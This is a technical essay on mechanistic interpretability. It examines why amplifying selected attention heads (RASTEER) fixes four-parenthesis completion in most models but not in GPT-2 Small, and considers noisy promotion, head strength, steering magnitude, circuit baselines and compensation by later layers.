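How noisy a head looks also depends on the test. With τ at 0.9 instead of 0.5, only scores of 5.4 or more would count, and the original head would have perfect precision. It would also have perfect precision if we kept τ at 0.5 and subtracted 5 from its score for every token in the vocabulary. The correct token would then score 1 and the others 0 or less, so the head would promote only the correct one. The subtraction doesn't change the head's effect on the prediction, because it shifts all tokens equally.

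F1 isn't very strict about noise either. If a head promotes the token on a share $r$ of the prompts that need it and on a share $f$ of those that don't, then with balanced data

$$F_1=\frac{2r}{1+r+f}.$$

A head can have an F1 of 0.67 without being selective. A head that promotes four parentheses on every prompt ($r=f=1$) gets this score, and so does one that never promotes them wrongly but misses half of the prompts that need them ($r=0.5$, $f=0$).

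### How common noise is

Rai and colleagues calculated precision and recall for the heads and feed-forward neurons of all seven models, averaged over the four sub-tasks. Most components score low on both measures. A few have high recall, and almost none have high precision. Rai and colleagues conclude that a prediction comes from many components that each favour the right token somewhat, and that very few promote it exclusively.

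The large group with low recall and low precision is weak evidence of noisy promotion. A head with low recall rarely promotes the parenthesis tokens when they are needed, and many of these heads probably do something unrelated to closing parentheses. The components with high recall and mediocre precision fit noisy promotion much better.

Averaging precision across sub-tasks may also make some selective heads look unselective. For example, a head might promote the four-parenthesis token on exactly the right prompts and never promote the other three tokens. Its precision would be 100% on one sub-task and undefined on the other three, where it makes no promotions. If the undefined values count as zero, its average would be 25%. Most accurate heads are accurate on only one sub-task, so this could affect quite a few of them.

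A feed-forward neuron in CodeLlama-7b shows how a component can come to promote two answers at once. A neuron is one of the hidden units in a feed-forward network. It adds a fixed vector $v$ to the residual stream, multiplied by a coefficient $m$ that depends on the prompt, so its direct contribution to token $t$ is

$$m\,(vW_U)[t].$$

Training fixes each token's score in $vW_U$, and the prompt changes only the coefficient that multiplies those scores. Neuron 11 in layer 19 (L19N11) has `)` among its ten lowest-scoring tokens, and both `)))` and `))))` among its fifty highest. On prompts that need one parenthesis, the coefficient averages −1.04, and because a negative coefficient turns low scores into high ones, the neuron promotes `)`. On prompts that need four, the coefficient averages 1.29, so the neuron promotes the correct token, `))))`, but also promotes `)))`.

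The coefficient multiplies the scores of both tokens, so it cannot change the ratio between them. Suppose $vW_U$ gives the four-parenthesis token a score of 2 and the three-parenthesis token a score of 1.8. A coefficient of 1.29 adds about 2.58 to the first and 2.32 to the second. Doubling the neuron's output doubles both amounts, and the gap grows from 0.26 to 0.52. Amplification therefore still helps the right answer here, but by much less than the size of the contribution suggests. Because the ratios are fixed, a neuron can be accurate on at most two sub-tasks (ties aside), the ones whose tokens it ranks highest and lowest of the four.

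Llama2-7b has a neuron in the same position that is accurate on the same two sub-tasks, presumably because Meta built CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further on code. But without steering, CodeLlama-7b gets 87% of the four-parenthesis prompts right and Llama2-7b gets 1%, so a noisy neuron of this kind evidently doesn't determine whether a model succeeds.

Attention heads don't have this restriction. What a head adds depends on the tokens it copies from, so its ranking of the four tokens can change freely from prompt to prompt. This is how one head in CodeLlama-7b can be accurate on all four sub-tasks. Heads may still be noisy for a related reason. The amount by which a head favours four parentheses over three is

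$$h\cdot(u_4-u_3),$$

where $u_4$ and $u_3$ are the columns of the unembedding matrix for the two tokens. The two tokens appear in similar places in code, so their columns are probably similar, and an output that strongly favours one will tend to favour the other. If so, some noise is a normal consequence of how a model represents closely related tokens.

Models also promote several candidates at once on other tasks. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies factual questions with several correct answers, which a model has to list one at a time. At each step, the model promotes all of the answers and suppresses those it has already given, and most heads contribute moderately to both. The comparison with parentheses is loose, because the other candidates in these questions are also correct answers, whereas `)))` is never correct on a four-parenthesis prompt. But the paper shows that a model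 can still answer correctly when a head promotes several candidates, provided that something else suppresses the unwanted ones.

### Whether noise prevents steering from working

If noise were a serious obstacle, amplifying the most selective heads should work best. Rai and colleagues tested this by ranking heads by precision, recall and F1. F1 gave the best results overall, and recall did better than precision. They see this as a sign that models depend more on noisy components than on selective ones.

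The difference between recall and precision was small, though, and they illustrate it with a slight advantage on four parentheses in GPT-2 Large. The choice of measure also had little effect on which heads RASTEER amplified, because the measure only breaks ties between heads that are accurate on the same number of sub-tasks. In GPT-2 Small, a 60-head edit includes the 12 accurate heads under any of the three measures, so the measure affects only the other 48.

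Recall had more influence in their arithmetic experiment. The models completed prompts containing two numbers and an operator, such as multiplication, with all numbers and answers between 0 and 500. Because this task has no sub-tasks, the researchers ranked heads by recall alone, so promoting wrong answers too did not lower a head's rank. Amplifying the top 30 heads raised Pythia-6.9b's accuracy from 14% to 35% on multiplication and from 20% to 35% on division. Llama3-8b's rose from 74% to 80% on multiplication. Rai and colleagues saw noisy promotion on this task as well, so a ranking that ignores noise can still find heads worth amplifying, at least in larger models.

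Another way to test this explanation is to remove the heads that promote wrong answers. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, using three models with seven to nine billion parameters. They gave each head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output, and optimised the gates so that the model would reproduce its own answers. They ran the optimisation once with a bonus for closed gates and once with a bonus for open ones, and counted a head as supporting those answers if its gate stayed open both times. They did this separately for confident wrong answers and confident right ones to look for heads that support errors.

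The method switches off six to eight heads, chosen from those that support confident errors and those that don't support confident correct answers. This raised accuracy on MMLU by only about one percentage point in each of the three models. The aim was to make the models' confidence more realistic, and the edit did that better than the alternatives tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off every head that supports confident errors cut accuracy from 60% to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

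This could mean that many heads that support wrong answers also support right ones. However, switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered accuracy to 21%, so the damage may simply come from losing too many heads. Neither result supports the idea that a few identifiable bad heads cause most errors. Both results are weaker evidence about GPT-2 Small, because they come from much larger models answering exam questions, and because Ren and colleagues removed heads, whereas RASTEER amplifies them.

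### The comparison of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium

GPT-2 Small could still be unusually noisy. To test this, Rai and colleagues again compared it with GPT-2 Medium, which matches it on four parentheses in both number of accurate heads and accuracy without steering.

The researchers took the 60 heads that RASTEER ranks highest in each model and calculated each head's F1 on three and on four parentheses. They sorted the heads by F1 on each sub-task and plotted the distributions for the two models.

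If noise explained the failure, GPT-2 Small should have had fewer heads with high F1 and more with low F1 than the other model on four parentheses. Its amplified heads would then miss the correct token more often or promote it on more of the wrong prompts. The difference between the models should also have been smaller on three parentheses, because steering works there in both. Amplifying 60 heads raises GPT-2 Small from 49% to about 100% on that sub-task.

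The distributions looked similar on both sub-tasks, with closely matching numbers of heads at high and low F1. Rai and colleagues concluded that noisy promotion doesn't distinguish GPT-2 Small from the other models and attributed the failure to "an unexplored factor".

Two models with similar F1 distributions responded in opposite ways to the same kind of edit, so the distribution alone can't determine whether steering works. One pair of models is enough to show this, but the comparison is too weak to rule out noise altogether as an explanation.

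### What similar F1 scores leave open

The main problem is that F1 doesn't measure whether a head promotes the right token more than its rivals. The two versions of the invented head above have the same F1 on four parentheses, yet amplifying one helps and amplifying the other does harm. Suppose 40 of the 60 heads in each model promote both three and four parentheses, but those in GPT-2 Medium promote four slightly more and those in GPT-2 Small promote three slightly more. The F1 distributions could be identical. Steering would tend to push Medium towards the right answer and Small towards the wrong one, which is roughly what a noise explanation would predict.

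The accuracy data do little to rule out this possibility, because 59 of the 60 heads in each model fail the 70% test on four parentheses, and the test doesn't show how close each one came to passing. F1 also doesn't measure the strength of a contribution, since doubling all of a head's scores doubles the threshold too.

The three-parenthesis results give another reason for caution. The two models have similar F1 distributions on that sub-task as well, but without steering GPT-2 Medium gets 93% of the prompts right and GPT-2 Small gets 49%. The F1 scores of the top 60 heads barely reflect whatever causes this gap, so they could also fail to reflect whatever separates the models on four parentheses.

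Rai and colleagues also compared the distributions by eye, without a statistical test, though a test might not have helped much. With 60 heads from each model, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard method for comparing distributions, would detect a difference at the 5% level only if the number of heads below some F1 value differed by about 15 between the models. Yet amplifying just five heads was enough to fix the four-parenthesis sub-task in three of the larger models. A difference in a few important heads could therefore determine whether steering works and still be nearly invisible in a plot of 60.

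The selection of heads makes the plots harder to interpret. The top 60 make up a much larger share of the heads in GPT-2 Small than in Medium. If the two models had equally good heads overall, the selection from Small should look worse, because it reaches further down the ranking. It doesn't look worse, which might mean that Small's heads are less noisy overall. The ranking might also explain the similarity, because it uses average F1 to choose the 48 heads in each model that aren't accurate on any sub-task. Choosing heads for high F1 tends to make the selected groups look alike, even if the models differ in the heads left out.

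Those remaining heads matter because the noise could come from components that RASTEER doesn't amplify. Rai and colleagues theorize that errors arise when unreliable components outweigh reliable ones, and RASTEER is meant to avoid selecting the unreliable ones. Their test examined only the heads that RASTEER amplifies. In GPT-2 Small, 84 other heads and all of the feed-forward networks also contribute to the final scores. If these raise the score for three parentheses enough, the answer can stay wrong even when every amplified head is accurate and selective. The F1 distributions of the top 60 heads would then be the same as in a model where steering works.

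The two models may also differ more before steering than their scores suggest, because an accuracy of 0% doesn't show how far `))))` is behind the top prediction. GPT-2 Small does much worse than Medium on three parentheses, so it could plausibly be further from the right answer on four. In that case, the same heads with the same level of noise could make `))))` the top prediction in Medium but not in Small.

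## Whether the chosen heads are strong enough to change the answer

The heads that RASTEER amplifies in GPT-2 Small might favour the right token but add too little to its score to change the answer. Rai and colleagues did not test this. They compared GPT-2 Small with GPT-2 Medium on the number of accurate heads and on F1, neither of which depends on how much a head adds to the token's score.

### Why accuracy and F1 don't measure strength

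The tests behind both measures compare a head's lens scores only with its other lens scores. Multiplying the head's output by any positive number $c$ on every prompt multiplies both sides of each comparison by $c$. The head still passes and fails on the same prompts, so its accuracy, precision, recall and F1 stay the same. RASTEER ranks heads by these measures alone, so a head would keep its rank even if its output shrank to a thousandth of its size. The top 60 heads are therefore the most reliable by these tests, but not necessarily the strongest.

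Strength varies a lot between heads, at least in CodeLlama-7b. In *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) gave this model 168 prompts that needed two, three or four closing parentheses. For each head they examined, they subtracted the lens score of the token with one parenthesis too few from that of the correct token, to filter out components that raise several tokens alike. A few heads accounted for most of the total. On prompts that needed two parentheses, head 0 in layer 30 and head 24 in layer 27 contributed the most. The layer 27 head favours two parentheses on every prompt, so it pushes the model towards the wrong answer when three or four are needed.

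All three researchers also worked on RASTEER, but that study does not report the same measurement for GPT-2 Small, and nobody else appears to have published it.

### How strong the heads have to be

Let $m$ be the model's margin on a prompt, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of its strongest distractor. Let $M$ be the sum of the chosen heads' margins, measured against that same distractor. If only direct contributions count, the edit corrects a wrong answer when $m+(\alpha-1)M$ is above zero, which for any α above 1 means

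$$M>\frac{-m}{\alpha-1}.$$

In an invented example, Models A and B both have a margin of −3, and RASTEER amplifies ten heads in each. Every head in Model B gives each token half the score that the matching head in Model A gives it, so the two sets of heads have identical accuracy and F1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before steering | −3 | −3 |
| Each head's score for the correct token | 1.2 | 0.6 |
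| Each head's score for the distractor | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Each head's margin | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Sum over ten heads ($M$) | 4 | 2 |
| Margin at α = 2 | +1 | −1 |

The same edit corrects Model A's answer but not Model B's. Correcting Model A requires an α above 1.75, while correcting Model B requires one above 2.5, which is outside the range of 1.1 to 2.0 that Rai and colleagues searched. At α = 2, correcting Model B would require at least 16 such heads instead of ten.

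The result is very sensitive to α because multiplying a head's output by α adds only α − 1 times that output. With a margin of −3, $M$ has to exceed 3 at α = 2, 6 at α = 1.5 and 30 at α = 1.1, so the heads must be ten times as strong at the bottom of RASTEER's range as at the top. JUICE, which multiplied head outputs by 5 in the study of contradictory facts, needs only a quarter of the strength that RASTEER needs at α = 2. Rai and colleagues chose α separately for each model on their development prompts but don't report the values, so the edits to GPT-2 Small and Medium may have differed in size just because α did.

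All of this follows from the definitions, so it shows only that weak heads could cause the failure in GPT-2 Small. To find out whether they do, we would need the margins of the model and its heads on the four-parenthesis prompts.

The published accuracies are compatible with the explanation. Without steering, GPT-2 Small gets 49% of the three-parenthesis prompts right. Those prompts differ only in a number, so their margins are probably all close to zero, some above and some below, and even weak heads could make them all positive. The model gets every four-parenthesis prompt wrong, and its margins there could be far below zero. An edit of about the same strength could then fix the three-parenthesis sub-task but fail on the four-parenthesis one.

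I see no obvious reason, though, for single heads to be weaker in GPT-2 Small than in Medium. Medium has more than twice as many heads, so if the heads together added similar amounts to the logits in both models, each head in Small would add more on average. A very negative $m$ therefore seems a more likely explanation than weak heads.

If the chosen heads are too weak, $M$ is positive but too small, and a larger α should help. If $M$ is zero or negative, the problem is noise or the choice of heads. If $M$ is large enough and the answer still doesn't change, the sum of direct contributions must describe the edit's effect poorly.

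### What the final normalisation changes

Amplifying heads also changes the standard deviation in the final normalisation from $\sigma$ to some new value $\sigma'$. For the choice between two tokens, this matters less than one might expect. Let $B$ be the part of the margin that comes from the learned bias $b$ in the normalisation. If we measure $M$ with the original $\sigma$ and the learned weights $\gamma$, the margin after the edit is

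$$m'=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\bigl(m-B+(\alpha-1)M\bigr)+B.$$

When the bias $B$ is zero, normalisation only multiplies the margin by a positive number. If $\sigma$ grew by a quarter, Model A's margin would fall from 1 to 0.8, and its answer would still be right. Rescaling can change the answer only when $B$ isn't zero, because the model doesn't rescale the bias. The 49% error that Baroni and colleagues measured in GPT-2 Small is therefore less of a problem here, since it concerns a single token's logit, while the margin is the difference between two logits.

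The weights $\gamma$ matter more in practice because they multiply each entry of the vector by a different number, which can change which token a head favours. The formulas in the RASTEER study omit $\gamma$, so their scores are reliable only if the software has already multiplied $\gamma$ into the unembedding matrix.

### Why a larger α may not help

A larger α may not make up for weak heads, because the condition above covers only one competing token, while greedy decoding picks the highest logit in the whole vocabulary. Suppose that in Model A the correct token starts with a logit of 10, the distractor with 13 and an unrelated line break token with 4. The ten heads together contribute 12, 8 and 15 to these logits. At α = 2 the logits are 22, 21 and 19, and the model picks the correct token. At α = 4 they are 46, 37 and 49, and the model produces a line break. The edit works only when α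 is between 1.75 and 3.

The heads in this example would pass both of Rai and colleagues' tests, because neither test requires the correct token to beat unrelated ones.

The same thing happens when a method adds a vector instead of multiplying an output. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model that stores one vector for each context and turns it directly into logits. They proved that as the strength of the added vector grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Only the tokens that the vector favours most keep rising. The reason is easy to see for RASTEER too, as long as contributions simply add up. If $S_t$ is the total score that the chosen heads give to token $t$, then

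$$\frac{d\ln p_t}{d\alpha}=S_t-\sum_v p_vS_v.$$

The probability $p_t$ rises while $S_t$ is above the average score of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. As α grows, probability moves to the tokens with the highest scores, so this average rises and eventually exceeds every $S_t$ except the highest. Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven real models, from a small GPT to modern ones.

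Stronger edits also make a model worse at handling ordinary text. Li and colleagues found that their combined score for truthful and informative answers rose and then fell as the edit got stronger. Their edit did more damage to some models than to others. It raised the loss on web text from 2.56 to 2.92 in Alpaca and from 2.63 to 3.36 in Vicuna, although both are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong steering hurt performance about as much as halving the compute used for training.

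RASTEER's own edits were much milder. When Rai and colleagues amplified 20 heads, CodeLlama-7b solved 29.87% of the HumanEval problems instead of 30.48%, which is one fewer out of 164. Pythia-6.9b solved one more, and Llama2-7b rose from 11.58% to 17.07%. With up to 60 heads, CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b lost between 1 and 1.5 percentage points. An α somewhat above 2 would probably not do these models much harm. This is much less clear for GPT-2 Small, because 60 heads are 42% of its total.

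Penalizing damage during the search for multipliers can help keep it small. Stoehr and colleagues trained their multipliers to push the correct token above the wrong one by a chosen margin, with a penalty for any change to the model's other predictions. They also tried using lens scores directly as multipliers in GPT-2 Small. The lens scores were on a much larger scale than the trained multipliers, and the edit failed on the example they show. So even if we knew every head's margin, we would still have to find the right α by experiment.

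### Setting the size of an edit by a head's variation

RASTEER changes a head in proportion to its current output, so it barely changes a head whose output is small. Inference-time intervention, the method of Li and colleagues, instead shifts the head's activation by $c\,s\,\theta$, where $s$ is the activation's standard deviation along the direction $\theta$. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses the same formula to improve answers to maths problems. Its direction points from a head's average activation on questions the model gets wrong to its average on questions the model gets right.

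These two ways of setting the size can give very different results. For example, two heads might have activations along $\theta$ with the same standard deviation of 0.5, but an average of 6 in one head and 0.5 in the other. Doubling the output moves the activation by an average of 6 in the first head and 0.5 in the second, while a shift with $c$ = 15 moves both by 7.5. Values of this size are normal for the method. Li and colleagues chose 15 by trial and said they had no theoretical argument for the best value. In tests of which layers to edit, Dutta and colleagues used 15.66 for Llama-3.1-8B and 25.53 for Qwen3-4B. A shift this large can greatly change a head whose activation along $\theta$ is usually small, which RASTEER can't do with α at 2.

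Scaling the shift by each head's standard deviation doesn't make all heads contribute equally, however. After the head's output matrix, the shift adds $c\,s\,\theta W_O$ to the residual stream, so a head with half the standard deviation still adds half as much. Shifts of the same number of standard deviations can also differ greatly in their effect on the answer. When Li and colleagues moved heads by 20 standard deviations along random directions, the combined score barely rose, to 31.2%. Moving them by the same number of standard deviations along their usual directions gave 42.3%.

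Dutta and colleagues ran into a related problem when they compared edits to different groups of layers, because the same $c$ produced a different total change in each group. They therefore matched the groups on what they call the dose:

$$\text{dose}=c\sum_{h\in S}\lVert s_h\theta_hW_O^h\rVert.$$

The dose is the summed length of the vectors that the chosen heads $S$ add to the stream. Amplifying 60 heads in GPT-2 Small and 60 in GPT-2 Medium does not match the dose between the two models. Matching it would remove one difference between them, but wouldn't settle the question on its own, since two vectors of the same length can change the margin by different amounts.

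The size of an edit could also depend on how wrong the model is, which is closer to what the condition for $M$ requires. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses classifiers on the heads to estimate the probability that an answer is going wrong, and makes the edit proportional to it. On TruthfulQA, this scored 48.7% on one multiple-choice measure, compared with 43.0% without the adaptive strength, but did slightly worse on written answers, with 80.6% against 82.1%. The benefit might be clearer for parentheses, where the margin probably differs much more between sub-tasks than between prompts within one. RASTEER's α is fixed for each model, so GPT-2 Small gets the same α on four parentheses, where it is always wrong, as on one or two, where it is always right.

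## Effects that pass through later layers

The margin calculation in the previous section counts only what the amplified heads add directly to the final logits. But later heads and feed-forward networks also read the residual stream those heads have changed, so their own support for the right answer may rise or fall. If they cancel enough of the edit in GPT-2 Small, steering could fail there even if the amplified heads are reliable and strong enough.

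### What else an amplified head changes

Multiplying a head's output $h$ by α adds $(\alpha-1)h$ to the residual stream. In GPT-2, the feed-forward network in the same layer reads the altered vector first, followed by every component in the later layers. (Pythia models run the heads and the feed-forward network of a layer side by side, so a head can affect only the layers after its own.) Let $\Delta_c$ be the resulting change in what a later component $c$ contributes to the margin. If we leave out the final normalisation, the edit changes the margin by

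$$\Delta m=(\alpha-1)M+\sum_c\Delta_c,$$

where $M$ is again the sum of the chosen heads' margins.

Suppose the later changes add up to a fraction $g$ of the direct effect, so that the total is $(1+g)(\alpha-1)M$. Later components offset part of the edit if $g$ is negative and reinforce it if $g$ is positive. In the earlier example, doubling the heads' outputs raised Model A's margin from −3 to +1. If later components offset 30% of that gain, the margin reaches only −0.2 and the answer stays wrong. The heads' lens scores before the edit are the same with or without this offset.

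RASTEER ranks heads by their outputs at the last token, but it multiplies their outputs at every token of the prompt, because Rai and colleagues didn't want to assume that they knew where a closing parenthesis would be needed. What a head adds at an earlier position can affect the final logits only if a later head attends to that position. It can change both where later heads attend (through $W_Q$ and $W_K$) and what they copy (through $W_V$).

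*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) calculates from the weights alone how well each head's output aligns with what every later head reads. In GPT-2 Small, 61% of head pairs align better than chance through $W_Q$ and 55% through $W_K$, but only 25% do through $W_V$. Amplifying a head may therefore mostly change where later heads attend, though the weights only show which connections are possible, not which ones the model uses on a given prompt. The figures for GPT-2 Medium are almost the same, so they don't help explain why steering works in Medium but not in Small.

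An edit in an early layer passes through more components than one near the end. Five of the 12 heads in GPT-2 Small that are accurate on at least one sub-task are in the first half of the network, compared with two of 12 in GPT-2 Medium. This could give edits more side effects in Small. However, 14 of the 22 accurate heads in GPT-2 Large are in the first half, and amplifying 60 heads works in that model.

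### Amplifying the heads of a circuit

Rai and colleagues compared RASTEER with a baseline that chooses heads by their total effect on the answer, whether direct or indirect. They used activation patching to look for a circuit for each sub-task. They started from prompts that the model completed correctly and made a counterpart for each one by replacing an opening parenthesis with a token for two, so that the line needed one more closing parenthesis. They ran the model on the counterpart and saved the heads' outputs. Then they ran it on the original prompt, replaced one head's output with the saved one, and scored the head by

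$$E=\frac12\left[\frac{P^*(r')-P(r')}{P(r')}+\frac{P(r)-P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the correct token for the original prompt, $r'$ is the correct token for the counterpart, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the replacement. A head gets a high score if replacing its output makes $r$ much less likely or $r'$ much more likely. The researchers then averaged each head's scores over the sub-tasks and amplified the heads with the highest averages.

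Because the score uses relative changes, sub-tasks on which the model is very confident can dominate the average. For example, if a replacement raises $r'$ from 0.001 to 0.05 and lowers $r$ from 0.95 to 0.90, the first term is 49 and the second is about 0.06. The models get almost every prompt with one or two parentheses right, so the ranking may mostly reflect those easy sub-tasks.

In models with more than a billion parameters, the baseline worked about as well as RASTEER. But on four parentheses, the baseline gave GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large no benefit, even with 60 heads, and performance sometimes declined as the edit grew. Since RASTEER does work in Medium and Large, amplifying the heads a model needs for a task evidently doesn't always help. Patching measures the effect of a head carrying the wrong information, whereas steering has it carry the right information at up to twice the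 usual strength. For example, if later heads depend on an earlier head to find the open parentheses, doubling that head's output could shift their attention to the wrong place.

The two rankings also share some heads. For the five models in which a few RASTEER heads were enough, Rai and colleagues took each model's smallest set that reached about 100% on four parentheses (five or ten heads). Depending on the model, 20% to 100% of these heads also ranked high in the circuit analysis. In three of the larger models, they then amplified only the shared heads. This reached about 100% in Llama2-7b and in CodeLlama-7b, where the rankings shared three of five heads. In Pythia-6.9b, amplifying the single shared head brought no improvement.

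Pythia-6.9b did reach about 100% accuracy with either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads, one from each ranking, that left out the shared head. Rai and colleagues conclude that the model has redundant mechanisms for the task. The additive picture can explain this result if each set has a large enough $M$, especially since the model already gets most of these prompts right without steering. But some heads in the circuit set may work through later heads, possibly including heads in the other set. The accuracies don't show which explanation is correct, but they do show that a method can miss several useful heads in Pythia-6.9b and still succeed. GPT-2 Small may lack such alternatives.

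### Five extra heads in GPT-2 Medium

Rai and colleagues suggest that the baseline fails in smaller models because circuits include heads that do intermediate work, such as moving information between tokens, and that amplifying these heads makes the model unstable. They tested this in GPT-2 Medium, where editing ten RASTEER heads gives about 100% accuracy. When they also amplified five heads that the circuit analysis had identified at earlier positions, accuracy fell to 4%, and with ten such heads it fell to almost 0%.

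This is the study's most direct evidence that amplifying the wrong heads can ruin an otherwise successful edit. The study reports no control with randomly chosen heads, but its larger RASTEER edits partly make up for this. Amplifying 60 heads in GPT-2 Medium also works, although most of them aren't accurate on any sub-task, so the damage probably comes from the particular heads added rather than their number.

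It's less certain that the damage is indirect. Rai and colleagues point out that heads at earlier positions can't directly affect the output. But the same heads also have outputs at the last position, and the researchers usually amplify a head at every position. If they did so here, the extra heads also changed the final logits directly and may simply have boosted a wrong token.

GPT-2 Small could also have disruptive heads, and RASTEER can't avoid them because its ranking doesn't account for what heads do at earlier positions. If each model had five disruptive heads and the ranking were unrelated to whether a head is disruptive, a 60-head edit would include, on average, about two of them in Small and fewer than one in Medium.

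The other sub-tasks make this explanation less likely. The same kind of edit fixes the three-parenthesis sub-task in GPT-2 Small and keeps the model's perfect scores with one and two parentheses, which would not happen if the model were generally unstable. Any disruption would have to affect the four-parenthesis sub-task but not the three-parenthesis one, even though their prompts differ by only one function call.

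### What the circuit sizes add

The sizes of the circuits provide another check on the instability explanation. Rai and colleagues kept all feed-forward layers in each circuit and included the highest-scoring heads until the circuit was faithful, meaning that it accounted for at least 90% of the model's performance by this measure:

$$F=\frac{L_{\text{circuit}}-L_{\text{counterpart}}}{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{counterpart}}}.$$

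$L$ is the logit of the correct token divided by the highest logit. The three values come from the circuit on the original prompt, the full model on the counterpart, and the full model on the original prompt. A head is counted once for every position at which the circuit includes it, so a circuit's head count can exceed the number of heads in the model.

| Model | One | Two | Three | Four | Did the baseline help on four? |
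|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 1 | 1,264 | – | No |
| GPT-2 Medium | 15 | 11 | 3,454 | – | No |
| GPT-2 Large | 18 | 4,902 | 6,748 | – | No |
| GPT-2 XL | 10 | 8,179 | – | – | Yes |
| Llama2-7b | 9 | 24 | 50 | – | Yes |
| CodeLlama-7b | 31 | 23 | 5 | 152 | Yes |
| Pythia-6.9b | 6 | 5 | 146 | 157 | Yes |

A dash marks a sub-task for which the researchers didn't look for a circuit, because their method needs prompts that the model gets right and the model had no real success on that sub-task. This is why none of the GPT-2 models has a four-parenthesis circuit. The missing circuit can't explain why the baseline fails in the three smaller GPT-2 models, because GPT-2 XL and Llama2-7b lack it too. The ranking of heads for GPT-2 XL comes only from prompts with one and two parentheses, but amplifying the top heads still helped on prompts with four.

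The large three-parenthesis circuits fit the instability explanation better. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so a circuit of 1,264 has to cover at least nine positions. The prompts are about 13 tokens long, so the circuit includes roughly two-thirds of all combinations of head and position. Most of these are at earlier positions, where Rai and colleagues expect the disruptive heads to be. However, GPT-2 XL needed an even larger circuit for two parentheses, and the baseline worked there.

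The method may also have inflated these numbers. The counterpart of a three-parenthesis prompt needs four, and the GPT-2 models never get four right. The researchers wanted counterparts on which the model prefers the new answer to the old one, but they dropped this condition where no prompt met it. If a model responds almost identically to both prompts, the denominator of $F$ is close to zero and the score becomes unreliable.

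The table fits this suspicion fairly well. In five cases, a model has a circuit for some number of parentheses but gets almost nothing right with one more. Four of these circuits, all except the one for three parentheses in Llama2-7b, have more than a thousand heads. In 15 other cases, the model answers at least about half of the prompts correctly with one more parenthesis, and only one of those circuits has more than a thousand heads. So the sizes may partly measure what the models can't do, and the five added heads are the main evidence for the explanation.

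### Later components that offset an edit

Later layers can also weaken an edit without making the model unstable. Researchers first saw this kind of compensation when they removed heads. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John sentences that He and colleagues later used. They found heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and backup heads that contribute more when the main ones are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which introduces a way to find such backups, counts three main heads and eight documented backups for this task.

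In 2023, McGrath and colleagues saw similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda studied it more systematically in 2024 under the name self-repair. They attributed it partly to normalisation and partly to neurons that usually counteract an earlier head but do so less when that head is removed. They doubted that it had a single explanation.

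These studies removed heads, whereas RASTEER amplifies them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an account that could apply to both. They argue that the later components don't react to damage at all. They oppose the earlier component all the time, in proportion to its signal, so their opposition disappears together with the signal. If λ is the strength of the signal, a later component's contribution to the margin between the right and wrong answers is

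$$E(\lambda)=b+\gamma\lambda.$$

λ is 1 in the unedited model, 0 when the signal is removed, and −1 when it is reversed. The constants $b$ and γ belong to the later component, and γ is negative if that component opposes the earlier one. If the same linear relationship held for λ above 1, amplifying a head would make the later component oppose it more strongly.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small by changing the signal in two of the name-copying heads on 300 pairs of prompts. Seven of the ten later heads in the known circuit responded linearly, and all seven opposed the signal. Head 7 in layer 10 had the steepest slope, −0.89, which was seven times the next largest. But they only reduced or reversed the signal and never raised it above its normal strength. The response also flattened out when they reversed the signal very strongly, so it may not stay linear far above normal strength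 either.

Later components do not always oppose earlier ones. Ahmad and colleagues studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters as they judged whether statements were true or false. They found 52 later components that opposed the main signal and 16 that reinforced it. They had selected components whose outputs relate to truth or falsehood, so the ratio may not hold more generally. Because some later components reinforce the signal, $g$ could be positive for some edits.

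Whole layers can offset each other as well. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2025) found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other in five of seven major open-source model families. Layers adjust the strength of their correction according to the previous layer's output, and the effect is strongest on punctuation and numbers, which make up much of a parentheses prompt. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why some steering methods fail when the edit is small.

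A difference between families could explain why an edit works in one family and fails in another, but it can't by itself explain why steering fails in GPT-2 Small and works in the three other GPT-2 models. For the correction to explain that failure, it would also have to be stronger in Small than in the larger models.

### Whether small models compensate more

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that compensation depends strongly on model size in the Pythia family. Using the same name-copying task, they removed the most important heads from six models. The same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models, so they compared the models at the point where the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits to the margin. The rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits in the 410-million-parameter model, slightly more than the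 loss, but only about 0.12 in the 12-billion-parameter model.

The parentheses results would fit if small models compensate for amplified heads as strongly as for removed ones, since RASTEER fails only in the smallest model and the smaller models generally need more heads. But steering still works in GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, slightly fewer than the Pythia model that made up for the whole loss. So either GPT-2 Medium compensates much less on this task, or strong compensation for removed heads doesn't prevent amplification from working.

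The kind of compensation also matters. In the small Pythia model, Gupta and colleagues traced nearly three-quarters of the 0.5 logits to heads that attend back to the predicted name and lower its logit. When the model retrieves the name less strongly, these heads suppress it less. Head 7 in layer 10, the largest known source of compensation in GPT-2 Small, works the same way. The parentheses prompts contain only opening parentheses, so this head has no earlier copy of the answer to attend to and probably matters little for this task.

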